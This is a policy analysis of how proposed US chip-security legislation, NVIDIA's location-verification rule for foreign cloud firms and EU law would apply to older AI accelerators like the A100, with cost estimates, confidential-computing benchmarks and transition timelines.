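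The reporting duty has changed in a way that matters for ageing chips. Under the May 2025 bill, a licence holder had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The holder might not have had to report a chip that merely stopped responding. An amendment that Huizenga drafted for the previous year's defence bill, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2025), kept this standard with a one-year deadline.

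The June 2026 amendment lets Commerce choose whether to require reporting, but it widens the trigger. Companies might have to report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. Each GPU lost to a hardware fault could therefore lead to a report unless its owner could account for it.

The act has also shifted away from verifying what chips do. The May 2025 bill required Commerce to study ways to verify workloads and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. The June amendment does not mention either, although Commerce could still study any other method it considers appropriate.

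### When the act would reach a chip already abroad

The three drafts with full text neither exempt chips exported before the act becomes law nor impose a general duty to retrofit them. The May 2025 bill required a mechanism "before" a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The June amendment drops "before" and applies to any covered product "that is exported", re-exported or transferred. The natural reading is still that the duty starts with a new transaction, although a lawyer could argue that the new wording also covers chips that left the United States years ago.

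Suppose a company in Malaysia bought 1,000 A100s in 2022 and has run them in the same building ever since. On the natural reading, the main duty would not apply to those chips. After the rule took effect, they would need an approved mechanism if the company moved them to Singapore, which would be a re-export, or sold them to another Malaysian firm, which would be an in-country transfer. US export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

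A longer deadline leaves more chips outside the rule. If checks began a year after enactment, that year's sales would make up about 60% of all the computing power sold by then, at Epoch AI's growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year. With a 180-day deadline, sales between enactment and the first checks would make up about 36%. Some of those chips would stay in the United States, but exporters could ship the rest before any check applied.

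Under the June amendment, Commerce would assess stronger mechanisms within two years and could then take up to two more years to require them. The new requirement would apply "at the time" of an export, re-export or transfer, so a chip that stayed where it was would not need the upgrade either.

Both the May 2025 bill and the June 2026 amendment would separately let Commerce verify the ownership and location of a covered product that "has been exported", and keep a record of where each one is and who uses it. This wording fits the Malaysian A100s much better than the main duty does, so Commerce could ask to see them even if their owner didn't have to install anything.

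It is less clear who would have to answer. The June amendment lets Commerce demand information from anyone involved in making, selling, guarding or overseeing a covered product, but only if the product is "being exported", re-exported or transferred. The owner of chips that have stayed in place could argue that the amendment doesn't cover them, and so might the US distributor that originally sold the chips.

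### What would count as proof

An older chip could satisfy the act without cryptographically signing anything, because the mechanisms listed in the June amendment include on-site audits or inventories, company attestations, ping-based location checks and other methods that Commerce finds convincing. The amendment calls for reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", such as China or another country under a US arms embargo, so the verifier doesn't always need to know the chip's exact location.

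The drafts call only for "periodic" audits. Rehman, who has no legal background, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, since an operator who knows the date can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The wording allows Commerce to choose random dates but doesn't require it to.

Company attestations suit large American cloud companies best. A US-headquartered company could periodically confirm that all its chips are accounted for if it keeps continuous, secure control of them. The July 2025 draft required control over the chips and their operation. The June 2026 amendment added repair and disposal, which partly closes a loophole for old hardware, because a company could otherwise lose track of a chip sent to an outside repair shop. A foreign company could use this option only if it were a subsidiary of a US company or if Commerce judged it reliable.

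Staffing may influence which options Commerce prefers. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would require ten more full-time employees to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could not also inspect millions of GPUs, so Commerce would probably have to rely on outside auditors, companies' own statements or automated checks.

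The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require physical hardware changes for location checks, or mechanisms such as kill switches that may hinder a chip's function. Firmware that halts a chip when its licence runs out would probably count as such a mechanism. These clauses don't forbid Commerce from acting under other laws, and they still allow software and firmware updates. Commerce could therefore require a location update for the H100, but the act would not instruct it to require a new security device on the A100.

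Breaking the rules would count as violating the main US export-control law, which carries civil and criminal penalties. Commerce could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, but it would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### The dispute over feasibility

The June amendment limits the initial requirement to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. What Commerce may require, especially for older chips, could therefore depend on how the argument over feasibility is settled.

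The Semiconductor Industry Association made its "potentially infeasible" objection when it opposed the bill in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in a November interview that NVIDIA had privately said it could comply. Foster added that NVIDIA's representatives never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America, and the company did not respond to the magazine's requests for confirmation.

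Both sides have an interest in the outcome, so neither statement is strong evidence alone. Both could be true, because the association represents many chipmakers and NVIDIA may be able to do something that some other members can't. A secure ping needs a protected key, and it is unconfirmed whether chips from makers other than NVIDIA have one.

NVIDIA's conduct supports Foster's account more than the association's. NVIDIA requires foreign cloud firms to use a location-checking tool, so it would find it hard to argue that such checks are infeasible on its newest GPUs. The case for feasibility is weaker for Hopper but still reasonable, given the H100 prototype. Foster's account does not cover the A100, for which a signed ping is infeasible.

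The association's objection is also weak against audits. The drafts accept audits as an alternative to pings, and a chip of any age can be audited.

### Remote access

A location check can't detect a customer in China who rents a GPU in another country. The defence bill would address this separately by making the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

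Such a requirement could cover legacy accelerators more easily than a location rule could. It would apply to the rental, so it need not matter when the chip left the United States. The cloud company would have to identify its customer, which it could do from contracts, payments and identity documents, without any attestation from the chip, whether that chip was an A100 or a Blackwell GPU.

Commerce would still have to decide which chips to include. It could use the same performance categories as for exports, which would cover the A100, or set a threshold for the total computing power that a customer rents. Under such a threshold, a large group of A100s could require a licence even if a single one did not. If the rule covered only the newest models, customers could rent older ones instead, although they would need about three A100s to replace each H100.

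Attestation could help enforce such a rule, because a signed report can show which GPU a customer is using. But the report can't show whether the customer is acting for somebody else, so background checks on customers would matter more than the chip's age.

### NVIDIA's rule for foreign cloud companies

NVIDIA's 30 November requirement to use Fleet Intelligence applies to neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) based outside the United States. The rule doesn't depend on Congress, so it could affect chips in service sooner than the Chip Security Act.

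NVIDIA has not specified which GPU generations the rule covers, so it is uncertain how many of those chips it affects. It is also unclear whether a neocloud must enrol GPUs it bought before the announcement, and by what date. If the rule covers only new purchases, existing GPUs could stay outside it until the operator replaces them.

If the rule covers everything a neocloud owns, an A100 could comply just by appearing in the tool. If it requires a passing attestation, it would exclude the A100 and any Hopper GPU running with confidential-computing mode off. No one can say how the rule treats legacy chips until NVIDIA chooses between these two meanings of compliance.

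NVIDIA also has less power than a government over a company that ignores the rule. It can presumably refuse further sales or support, which would seriously threaten a neocloud that wants the next generation of GPUs but matter much less to one that buys used A100s from resellers and has no plans to deal with NVIDIA. The rule does have some official force, because the Commerce Department uses Fleet Intelligence records in its audits and a company with no records may attract attention.

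The rule leaves out many other owners. A foreign university, bank or manufacturer that runs its own GPUs is not a neocloud, and NVIDIA cannot impose its tool on a company that rents out only other makers' chips.

### Rules outside the United States

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI models and sets a threshold based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of which chips performed them. A developer who reaches the threshold with A100s therefore has the same duties as one who reaches it with Blackwell GPUs, and neither has to provide evidence signed by the hardware.

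European law could still affect American chip checks. The June amendment would require Commerce to explain how its regulations would apply in countries with laws that protect data privacy or require companies to keep data in the country, and to allow flexibility where those laws call for it. For example, an operator might be able to offer an on-site audit instead of using a tool that sends records about its machines abroad.

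### Where this leaves an A100

The same chip could be exempt in one situation and covered in another. The table shows what would apply if the June 2026 amendment's terms stay in the final defence bill and Commerce has issued its rule.

| What happens to the A100 | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It stays in a US data centre | Exempted from the Chip Security Act | The act would not apply to chips in the United States |
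| It stays with the same owner in Malaysia | Left unclear, probably exempted from the main duty | No new export or transfer, although Commerce may verify its location |
| Its owner sells it to another Malaysian firm | Covered by the Chip Security Act | The sale is an in-country transfer |
| A neocloud in Singapore rents it to a Chinese customer | Left unclear under the remote-access provision | Commerce would still have to define which chips and customers need a licence |
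| A neocloud outside the United States already owns it | Left unclear under NVIDIA's rule | NVIDIA has not specified the generations it covers |
| A European developer uses it to train a large model | No duty on the chip under the EU's AI Act | The duties apply to the model and its developer |

Resale is most likely to cause trouble for older hardware, since owners often sell their used chips when they buy new ones. If Commerce accepted only ping-based checks in Malaysia, nobody there could lawfully buy a used A100, because the chip has no key to sign its reply. If Commerce also accepted audits, the sale could go ahead as long as someone regularly checked that the chip was still there.

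## What would the transition cost, and who would pay?

Ping-based location checks would cost very little per chip if the chip can already sign its reply. Confidential computing can reduce a chip's output by about 1% to more than a third, depending mostly on the software. Replacing a chip that can't comply costs tens of thousands of dollars. The total cost therefore depends much more on what a rule requires owners to prove than on the price of any one device.

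### Firmware and landmark servers

In its 2024 report, IAPS estimated that a ping-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install, plus $2,000 to $6,500 a year for data-centre fees and maintenance, though IAPS called these figures "extremely tentative". At those rates, three dozen servers would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years, which is within the $1 million estimate. Spread over the 7 million Hopper and Blackwell GPUs that NVIDIA had shipped outside China by October 2025, $1 million is about 14 cents per chip.

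The cost of NVIDIA's own engineering is harder to estimate. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* puts the cost of rolling out the firmware update at less than $1 million. This appears to be the same IAPS estimate, but IAPS itemised only the server costs. At the high end, those would leave just $190,000 for writing and testing firmware for several kinds of chip, which seems too low. Still, even if NVIDIA spent $20 million, that would be less than $3 per chip.

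The estimate could be too low for other reasons. IAPS warns that placing several landmarks around each important city would make the checks harder to fool but would probably raise costs significantly. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed tracking requirements "untested", according to Newsroom America. If an update made even a small share of chips unreliable, repairs and lost work could easily cost more than the update itself.

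### Inspectors and government staff

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at CSET compared how many diverted chips physical inspections and ping-based checks would detect per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that they simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Ping-based checks detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

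Pings have a large cost advantage over inspections, as a rough calculation shows. If an inspection costs $10,000 in travel and staff time, a regulator could spend $1 million on 100 visits or on running the landmark network for several years. To match the network's 14 cents per chip, inspectors would have to check about 70,000 chips per visit, more than most sites have.

An error in the model could affect all 10 million scenarios, so their number is less reassuring than it sounds. The result also doesn't help with A100s, which would need inspections anyway.

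Avellar and Grunewald consider on-site inspections costly and labour-intensive, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Video inspections need fewer resources, but an operator could stage them or fake the feed with AI.

CBO expects the Chip Security Act to cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, based on ten more employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. That is about $2.4 million a year, or 0.5% of the $450 million the administration requested for the Bureau of Industry and Security in fiscal year 2027. If the bureau spent the whole $2.4 million on inspections at $10,000 each, it could make only 240 visits a year.

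CBO's estimate leaves out most of what companies would pay, including exporters' costs for location checks or audits. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, which the government may refuse, so CBO does not count new licence conditions as a mandate on business. It counts only the requirement that firms without a licence answer requests for information, which it expects to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large private-sector mandate.

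### Performance lost to confidential computing

An H100 can sign an attestation report only in confidential-computing mode, which slows it down, so a rule requiring attestation at all times would reduce performance for H100 owners. Blackwell GPUs can attest with the mode off, so their owners would lose performance only if a rule or a customer required the mode for another reason.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports tests that ran the same work on one server with eight B200s, changing only whether confidential computing was on. The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing low overhead, but some of their results show high overhead.

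Most of the loss on a single GPU comes from communication with the main processor. The processor took 15.7 microseconds to send the GPU an instruction with confidential computing on, compared with 3.45 microseconds with it off. A language model may need about 180 instructions to produce one token for each request it is handling. Confidential computing made this step take 2.41 times as long when the researchers sent 181 instructions separately, but only 1.04 times as long when they recorded the instructions beforehand and sent them as a bundle.

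The loss in output depends heavily on software. With a standard version of SGLang, a program for running language models, a small model on one B200 lost 34% to 39% of its output because the GPU had to stop after every step while the main processor collected the latest token. The researchers then changed SGLang so that the GPU no longer had to wait. With that change, a different model lost a median of 1.2% across ten combinations of input and output length, and 6.5% in the worst case.

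When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the links between them causes a slowdown that software can't remove. A model with 229 billion parameters produced about 1.5% less output on four GPUs and about 3% less on eight. On eight GPUs, the loss fell from 14.4% with 256-token answers to 1.1% with 2,048-token answers, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the question.

Training slowed more, because the GPUs exchange data throughout. Confidential computing made each training step on eight GPUs take about 10% to 13% longer. That range excludes the paper's test with 8-bit arithmetic, in which each step took 24% longer. The researchers did not test training across several servers, where the slowdown could be larger because confidential computing blocks the direct path between the network card and the GPU's memory.

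The best recent figures for Hopper come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). The researchers, from Mozilla's Anonym, ran two language models on a single H100 rented from Google's cloud. Confidential computing cut the smaller model's output by 15%, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second. It cut the larger model's output by 17% and lengthened the wait for its first token by 28%.

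The paper gives the two losses as 17.7% and 21.1%, because it divides the difference by the lower figure. Those percentages equal the share of extra hardware an owner would need to restore the original output. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15% to 25% more capacity as a starting point.

Hopper's losses look much worse than Blackwell's best results, but the two studies used different models and software, so the chip may not be the main reason for the gap. Better software might also reduce the losses on an H100.

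An owner might avoid most of the loss by switching an H100 into confidential-computing mode only for occasional checks. One hour a month is about 0.14% of the chip's time. The server would still need a main processor that supports the mode, and the regulator would have no signed evidence between checks.

### A site with 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a company runs 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, or $3 billion in total. The per-chip price is a reasonable round number, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Kumar, 2026) compares the price of a Blackwell GPU to that of a new Tesla Model 3.

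The closest published figure for the cost of equipment around the chips, such as network taps and an auditing environment, is a limit on what people would accept rather than an estimate. Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept a retrofit only if it costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. For this site, those limits are $300 million and $30 million, or $24,000 and $2,400 for each server with eight accelerators. They would be somewhat higher if the monitored hardware included the servers and network.

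Installation may also take chips out of service. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $5 per accelerator-hour, each day with the whole site offline would lose between $4.8 million and $12 million in rent. At $3 an hour, four days of downtime would cost $28.8 million, almost as much as the 1% ceiling allows for the entire retrofit. Installers could reduce the loss by working during planned maintenance.

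| Cost for 100,000 accelerators | Amount | Share of the $3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Added equipment, lower ceiling | $30 million | 1% |
| Added equipment, upper ceiling | $300 million | 10% |
| One day out of service | $4.8 million to $12 million | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| Extra chips to offset confidential computing: running models on Blackwell, tuned software | $46 million to $93 million | 1.5% to 3% |
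| The same, for training on Blackwell | $300 million to $390 million | 10% to 13% |
| The same, for running models on Hopper | $530 million to $630 million | 18% to 21% |
| Replacing every accelerator | $3 billion | 100% |

The rows for confidential computing are rough, because they extrapolate to a whole data centre from tests on one to eight GPUs. But they suggest that lost performance could easily cost more than the added equipment. Even at the 1.5% loss measured on four Blackwell GPUs, the extra chips needed to make up for it would cost more than Cankaya's lower ceiling. This favours methods that leave the accelerator running normally, such as pings, attestation with confidential computing off, and passive taps.

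Replacement would rarely cost the full $3 billion. The owner of a site with A100s could match their computing power with about 32,000 H100s, because Epoch AI counts an A100 as 0.32 of an H100. At $30,000 each, those would cost $960 million. The owner would have replaced the A100s eventually, so part of the cost is paying sooner. At a 10% annual cost of capital, buying two years early would cost about $170 million, plus whatever the A100s would have earned in those two years beyond their running costs and resale value.

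Retrofitting also compares less well with replacement as chips age, because a network tap or a guard costs roughly the same whether the chips are old or new. At Epoch AI's assumed price of $12,000 each, 100,000 A100s cost $1.2 billion when new, so the 1% ceiling would be only $12 million, and less at their current value. A retrofit that is cheap relative to Blackwell GPUs could therefore cost more than a group of A100s is worth.

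### Who would pay

The chipmaker would initially pay for firmware and could recover the money through higher prices. NVIDIA already provides Fleet Intelligence for free. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA will also keep checking on equipment at customers' sites and is creating posts for a chief compliance officer and a head of national security. NVIDIA has not said what any of this costs. Foreign neoclouds that have to use Fleet Intelligence will at least have to pay their own staff to install it and deal with failed checks.

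Large cloud companies would bear most of the cost of downtime and lost performance because they own most of the chips. They could spread fixed costs over many chips and pass some of the expense on to customers. But if a rule applied only to clouds in some countries, customers could move to competitors elsewhere, and the regulated clouds would have to absorb more of the cost.

Universities and other small owners would pay the most per chip. A university with 64 accelerators at $30,000 each has $1.92 million worth of chips, so Cankaya's ceilings would limit its spending to $192,000 or $19,200. One guard on duty around the clock, at $30 an hour, would cost about $263,000 a year, which exceeds even the higher ceiling. For the site with 100,000 accelerators, the same guard would cost less than 0.01% of what the chips are worth. Small owners could afford pings or an occasional audit, but probably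 not a guarded site.

Who pays for an audit depends on who carries it out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the exporter or an accredited private auditor could do the checks, although no accreditation system exists yet. If the Bureau did them, taxpayers would pay. Otherwise, exporters would presumably pay and try to pass the cost on to buyers. An auditor whom the exporter chooses and pays has a reason not to find problems, so the government would still need some staff to check the auditors.

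An exemption for small sites would spare universities but create a loophole. Smugglers have already used university purchases to get chips into China, and a company could divide a large group of chips among several small sites. A safer rule would exempt small owners only from the expensive measures and still require them to report sales and allow audits.

Compensation would shift the cost to taxpayers. If governments offered to replace the A100s sold in the year to January 2023 with the same amount of newer computing power, they would need at most about 300,000 H100s, costing up to $9 billion. Those A100s provide only about 1.5% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. For the same money, governments could fund 900,000 inspections at $10,000 each. Paying to replace old chips therefore seems poor value unless a treaty requires evidence that inspectors can't provide.

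Public money might achieve more if it funded research. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple propose a three-year programme of around $30 million to develop FlexHEGs, sealed processors that would check how a chip is used. They argue that no company has the right mix of skills, money and incentives to build this alone, and that private firms tend to underinvest in public goods such as security. The programme would cost no more than the 1% ceiling for a single site with 100,000 accelerators. It would aim for a working prototype, not a finished product, and because the design would go into new chips, it would do little for owners of existing ones.

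### Would buyers abroad go elsewhere?

Losing customers could cost NVIDIA far more than the firmware. IAPS's upper estimate for the whole ping-based system is $1 million, slightly less than the value of an order for 34 chips at $30,000 each. Foreign buyers may worry that the United States could monitor their chips or later switch them off, and may choose another supplier. Tech Policy Press also objects that the Chip Security Act could do more harm than good while the United States is negotiating AI deals country by country.

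Supporters of the act expect the opposite. The Center for AI Safety's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* argues that without location checks, the Bureau of Industry and Security must either restrict exports broadly, which encourages buyers to choose Chinese chips, or approve more exports and allow more smuggling. If companies could prove where their chips were, the bureau could approve more sales at less risk. IAPS likewise suggests that location checks could reduce the need for export bans on whole countries.

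Ammann and Dalrymple compare AI hardware to used cars before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because sellers couldn't prove how far a car had travelled. They think chips that could prove how they were being used would make it feasible to export AI hardware widely. This argument applies best to future chips with the new processor. A ping from an H100 shows roughly where the chip is, which is useful to an export official but much less so to an ordinary customer.

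Whether verified chips would sell more widely depends on what the US government offers in return for verification. If a government in Southeast Asia accepts location checks and still can't get licences, its companies gain nothing. CBO expects the bureau to deny more licences under the act, and very few additional people and firms to face penalties. The US could still loosen export rules later, but this estimate gives buyers little reason to count on that.

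The risk of lost sales also depends on what else buyers can get. The Center for AI Safety says that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year. That figure seems to understate what Huawei can sell, since the estimate of about 1.25 million Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 averages more than 600,000 a year. Outside supply may explain the gap. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a US think tank.

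Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI, so if a foreign buyer cancelled an order, NVIDIA could probably sell the chips to someone else. It could probably also find other buyers for chips that would otherwise have gone to smugglers. Lost sales would become a more serious concern for the industry if the shortage ended or Chinese chips caught up, because buyers could then refuse location checks and still get the computing power they wanted.

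## How long would the transition take?

Software updates could reach some existing chips within months. Chips with stronger built-in attestation would take years to develop, and today's chips would keep running for years after the new ones went on sale. New chips would still soon supply most of the world's computing power, because the total is growing so fast. About two and a half years after every new chip could attest, older chips would supply only about a tenth of the total, though that tenth would be nearly as much computing power as the whole world had when the change began.

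### Software and retrofits

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a staged rollout. Exported chips would first get new firmware with a simple operating licence. Tamper-evident hardware would come next, for places that inspectors can occasionally visit. Later generations would resist tampering well enough to make visits less necessary. CNAS expects the work to take "months in the most optimistic case, years in the most likely case".

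A firmware update is the retrofit most likely to take only months, since developers already have a rudimentary location check running on the H100. But owners would also have to install the update, and NVIDIA's monitoring tool still covers only a small minority of the company's GPUs. Using that tool has mostly been optional so far, so adoption would presumably be faster if the law required it.

Fitting equipment around the chips need not be slow either. A site with 100,000 accelerators has about 12,500 eight-chip servers, which 25 crews could finish in 50 working days if each crew fitted ten servers a day. Designing equipment that can withstand an attack takes longer. Lucid Computing's project to retrofit and test two servers will take 18 months, and Cankaya expects a tap for copper cables to need at least a year of preparation before manufacture. Nobody has yet met the design goal of a retrofit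 in weeks or months.

Larger systems would take years, according to published estimates. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI work in data centres appears possible within a few years of serious effort, including the time to build and install special hardware. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an independent forecaster's blog post, cites an estimate that deploying retrofitted guarantee processors would take two to four years.

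### Where the estimate for new chips comes from

Ansari writes that the hardest mechanisms need 18 months to four years of research and development, then four more years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years. Ansari credits both estimates to the CNAS report, whose summary gives only the one for research and development.

The CNAS figure covers only the work of closing security gaps in current chips, mainly by making them tamper-evident or tamper-proof, and it assumes that leading chip companies do that work. The time also depends on who might try to tamper with the chips. According to the forecaster's post, CNAS's detailed timetable allows four to eight years for chips that a state could not tamper with. The forecaster subtracts about a year for progress since 2024, but is unsure whether that is right.

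The 18-month estimate is best read as the time needed once a company like NVIDIA commits its engineers. Chip companies don't seem to have started work when CNAS published its report in January 2024. If they had, the 18 months would have ended in July 2025. The forecaster found that other organisations had led the work on tamper-proofing and that the guarantee-processor project had stalled.

NVIDIA's release cycle could lengthen the transition, because a feature that misses one chip generation may have to wait about two years for the next. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold its first H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and its first B200s in the last quarter of 2024. NVIDIA's Rubin chips began shipping only recently.

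Suppose NVIDIA began work in January 2027 and released new generations in late 2028 and late 2030. A feature that took 18 months to develop would be ready in mid-2028, probably too late for a chip due to ship that autumn, so it would reach buyers in late 2030, nearly four years after work began. A feature that took four years would just miss the 2030 chip and reach buyers in late 2032, after nearly six years. A mid-generation update might allow an earlier release. The B300, for example, followed the B200 by about half a year.

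The four years for deployment, however, look too long. Blackwell's share of NVIDIA's combined sales of Blackwell, H100 and H200 chips rose from 23% to 88% in three quarters. The A100, which has no protected key, provides evidence over a longer period. NVIDIA sold about a million A100s and A800s (the A100's variant for China) in 2022 and 2023. By the end of 2025, just over three years after the first H100 sales, those chips made up less than 3% of the NVIDIA computing power sold since 2022. Buyers switched without any legal requirement because they wanted faster chips, which also had protected keys.

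### What a new chip could contain

The most detailed proposal for new silicon is Petrie's embedded off-switch. Thousands of small circuits, which Petrie calls security blocks, would sit throughout the accelerator. Each would perform some simple but essential task, such as part of an addition or the routing of data, and would stop performing it without a current licence:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero and does nothing.
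2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner forwards it to whoever issues licences, such as a regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can use it twice.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuit, and adds to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops again.

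The design is meant to stop a secret project with a billion dollars from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. An attacker can break a firmware licence by defeating one check, but to break this design they would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits right beside them. That would take thousands of precise edits on every chip, and common circuit-editing tools are too coarse for the features on modern accelerators.

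The blocks would take up little space. A compact signature-checking circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings each block to just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. This estimate leaves out the circuits that would carry random numbers and licences around the chip, but those would have to be very large to change the conclusion.

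Issuing the licences would be a bigger job. In Petrie's example, each block receives two licences a day, so for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the regulator would have to sign about 230,000 licences a second. A thief who stole the signing key could unlock every chip, so Petrie suggests requiring several parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. Licences should also last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down a data centre.

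In the main design, the blocks hold no secret that an attacker could extract. Without a secret they also can't sign anything, so, like firmware licences, they would not replace attestation, though they would make a licensing rule much harder to evade.

Ansari compares the blocks with two other ways to meter a chip's work. One is the guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see its most distinctive advantages in international agreements. A single processor is easier to seal than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but an attacker has to defeat only one. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through the processor.

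The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing performance counters, which track operations, memory use and network traffic. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest owner because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari suggests using them first for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and keeping guarantee processors for cases that need stronger evidence. Regulators could then start before new chips were ready.

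### How fast new chips would dilute the old ones

A simple model shows how quickly legacy chips would lose importance. Suppose the world's total computing power grows by a factor G each year, nothing retires, and from a certain day every new chip can attest. After t years, the legacy share is:

1 ÷ Gᵗ

At G = 2.3, the legacy share is about 19% after two years and 4% after four. Recent growth has been faster. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated 3.3-fold growth a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), but that trend included the surge that followed ChatGPT, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023. The latest figure, from November 2026, is 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity in a year. At that rate, the legacy share falls to 15% after two years, 10% after about 2.4 years and 2% after four.

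Adding these 2.4 years to the release-cycle example means new chips would reach 90% of computing power between early 2033 and early 2035. That is six to eight years from January 2027, close to Ansari's total, although this estimate allows more time for development and less for deployment.

The share of older chips would fall more slowly when measured by number of chips than by computing power, because each new chip does more work. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google TPUs shipped through its supplier Broadcom rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled. An inspector who has to visit or count every legacy chip would therefore have more work than the model suggests.

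### When do old chips retire?

Estimates of a chip's service life depend on what counts as retirement. Epoch AI measured how long developers kept using a chip to train frontier models, defined as the ten largest by training computation when published. In a sample of only five designs, the V100 and newer chips that had dropped out of such use, the median was 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. By that median, the H100 would be leaving frontier training about now.

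Most chips then move to other work. The Chip Letter, summarizing an *Economist* article, reports that large cloud companies typically assume their chips will stay in use for four to six years, while others think two to three is more realistic. The dispute matters to investors because a shorter life would mean lower profits. Fortune (2025) reports one estimate that the largest companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

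Chips can stay in use after their accounting life ends, though. Fortune also cites the research firm Alpine Macro, which argues that old chips stay useful because running finished models often doesn't require the latest hardware, and an owner can use more chips instead of faster ones. Software has made the five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. Epoch AI says that most chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service, and that a shortage of computing power is likely soon, which would give owners another reason to keep old chips running. At the 0.45% annual replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, hardware faults would remove less than 2% of chips in four years.

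We can add retirement to the model by assuming that every chip runs for exactly L years after its sale, and that sales have long grown by the same factor G. The legacy share is then:

(1 − Gᵗ⁻ᴸ) ÷ (Gᵗ − Gᵗ⁻ᴸ)

The table uses a life of five years, the middle of the cloud companies' range.

| Years after every new chip can attest | Legacy share, G = 2.3, no retirement | Legacy share, G = 2.6, no retirement | Legacy share, G = 2.6, five-year life | Original legacy computing power still running, five-year life |
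|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 38% | 38% | 99% |
| 2 | 19% | 15% | 14% | 95% |
| 3 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 86% |
| 4 | 4% | 2% | 1% | 62% |
| 5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

Retirement barely changes the share, because nearly all of the change comes from growth. It also removes little of the old computing power for the first three years, because sales have grown so fast that few chips in the stock are close to five years old at any time. A three-year life would make a real difference, with about 65% of the old computing power still running after two years and none after three. In practice, some owners would keep their chips much longer, so the last column would not drop straight to zero.

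### Why a small share can still matter

If every chip sold since the end of 2025 had been able to attest, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold before then would make up about 2% of the world's computing power by the end of 2029. But if they all still worked, they would be enough for 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s. O'Gara and colleagues say frontier systems are typically trained on "more than 100,000" H100s.

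The share is the better measure when a rule concerns keeping pace with rivals. O'Gara and colleagues note that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold each year over the last decade. After four more years at that rate, a single frontier run would need about 256 times as much. The whole 2025 stock could not supply that in the same time, so a state that cheated with old chips alone would fall behind.

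The absolute number of old chips matters when a fixed amount of computation is dangerous. An A100 can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about three months. They could still do this in 2030, and better algorithms would let them produce a more capable model with the same computation. A treaty meant to prevent anyone from training a model that could help design a biological weapon would therefore have to account for old chips even if they made up only 2% of the total.

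If the stock of AI hardware keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, each year of delay before new chips can attest will multiply the legacy stock by 2.6. Chipmakers had sold roughly 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026, so a two-year wait from then would leave a legacy stock of about 280 million, although many of those would already satisfy a rule that requires chips to attest only to their identity and firmware.

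### What could lengthen the schedule

Factory capacity affects how long the transition takes because it limits how fast the installed stock of AI hardware can grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins an accelerator to its memory, limited production in 2025, while the supply of processor dies did not. Security blocks would use slightly more of the die, so they would hardly reduce output. But if shortages of memory or packaging cut growth to 1.5-fold a year, legacy hardware would still make up 20% of the stock after four years.

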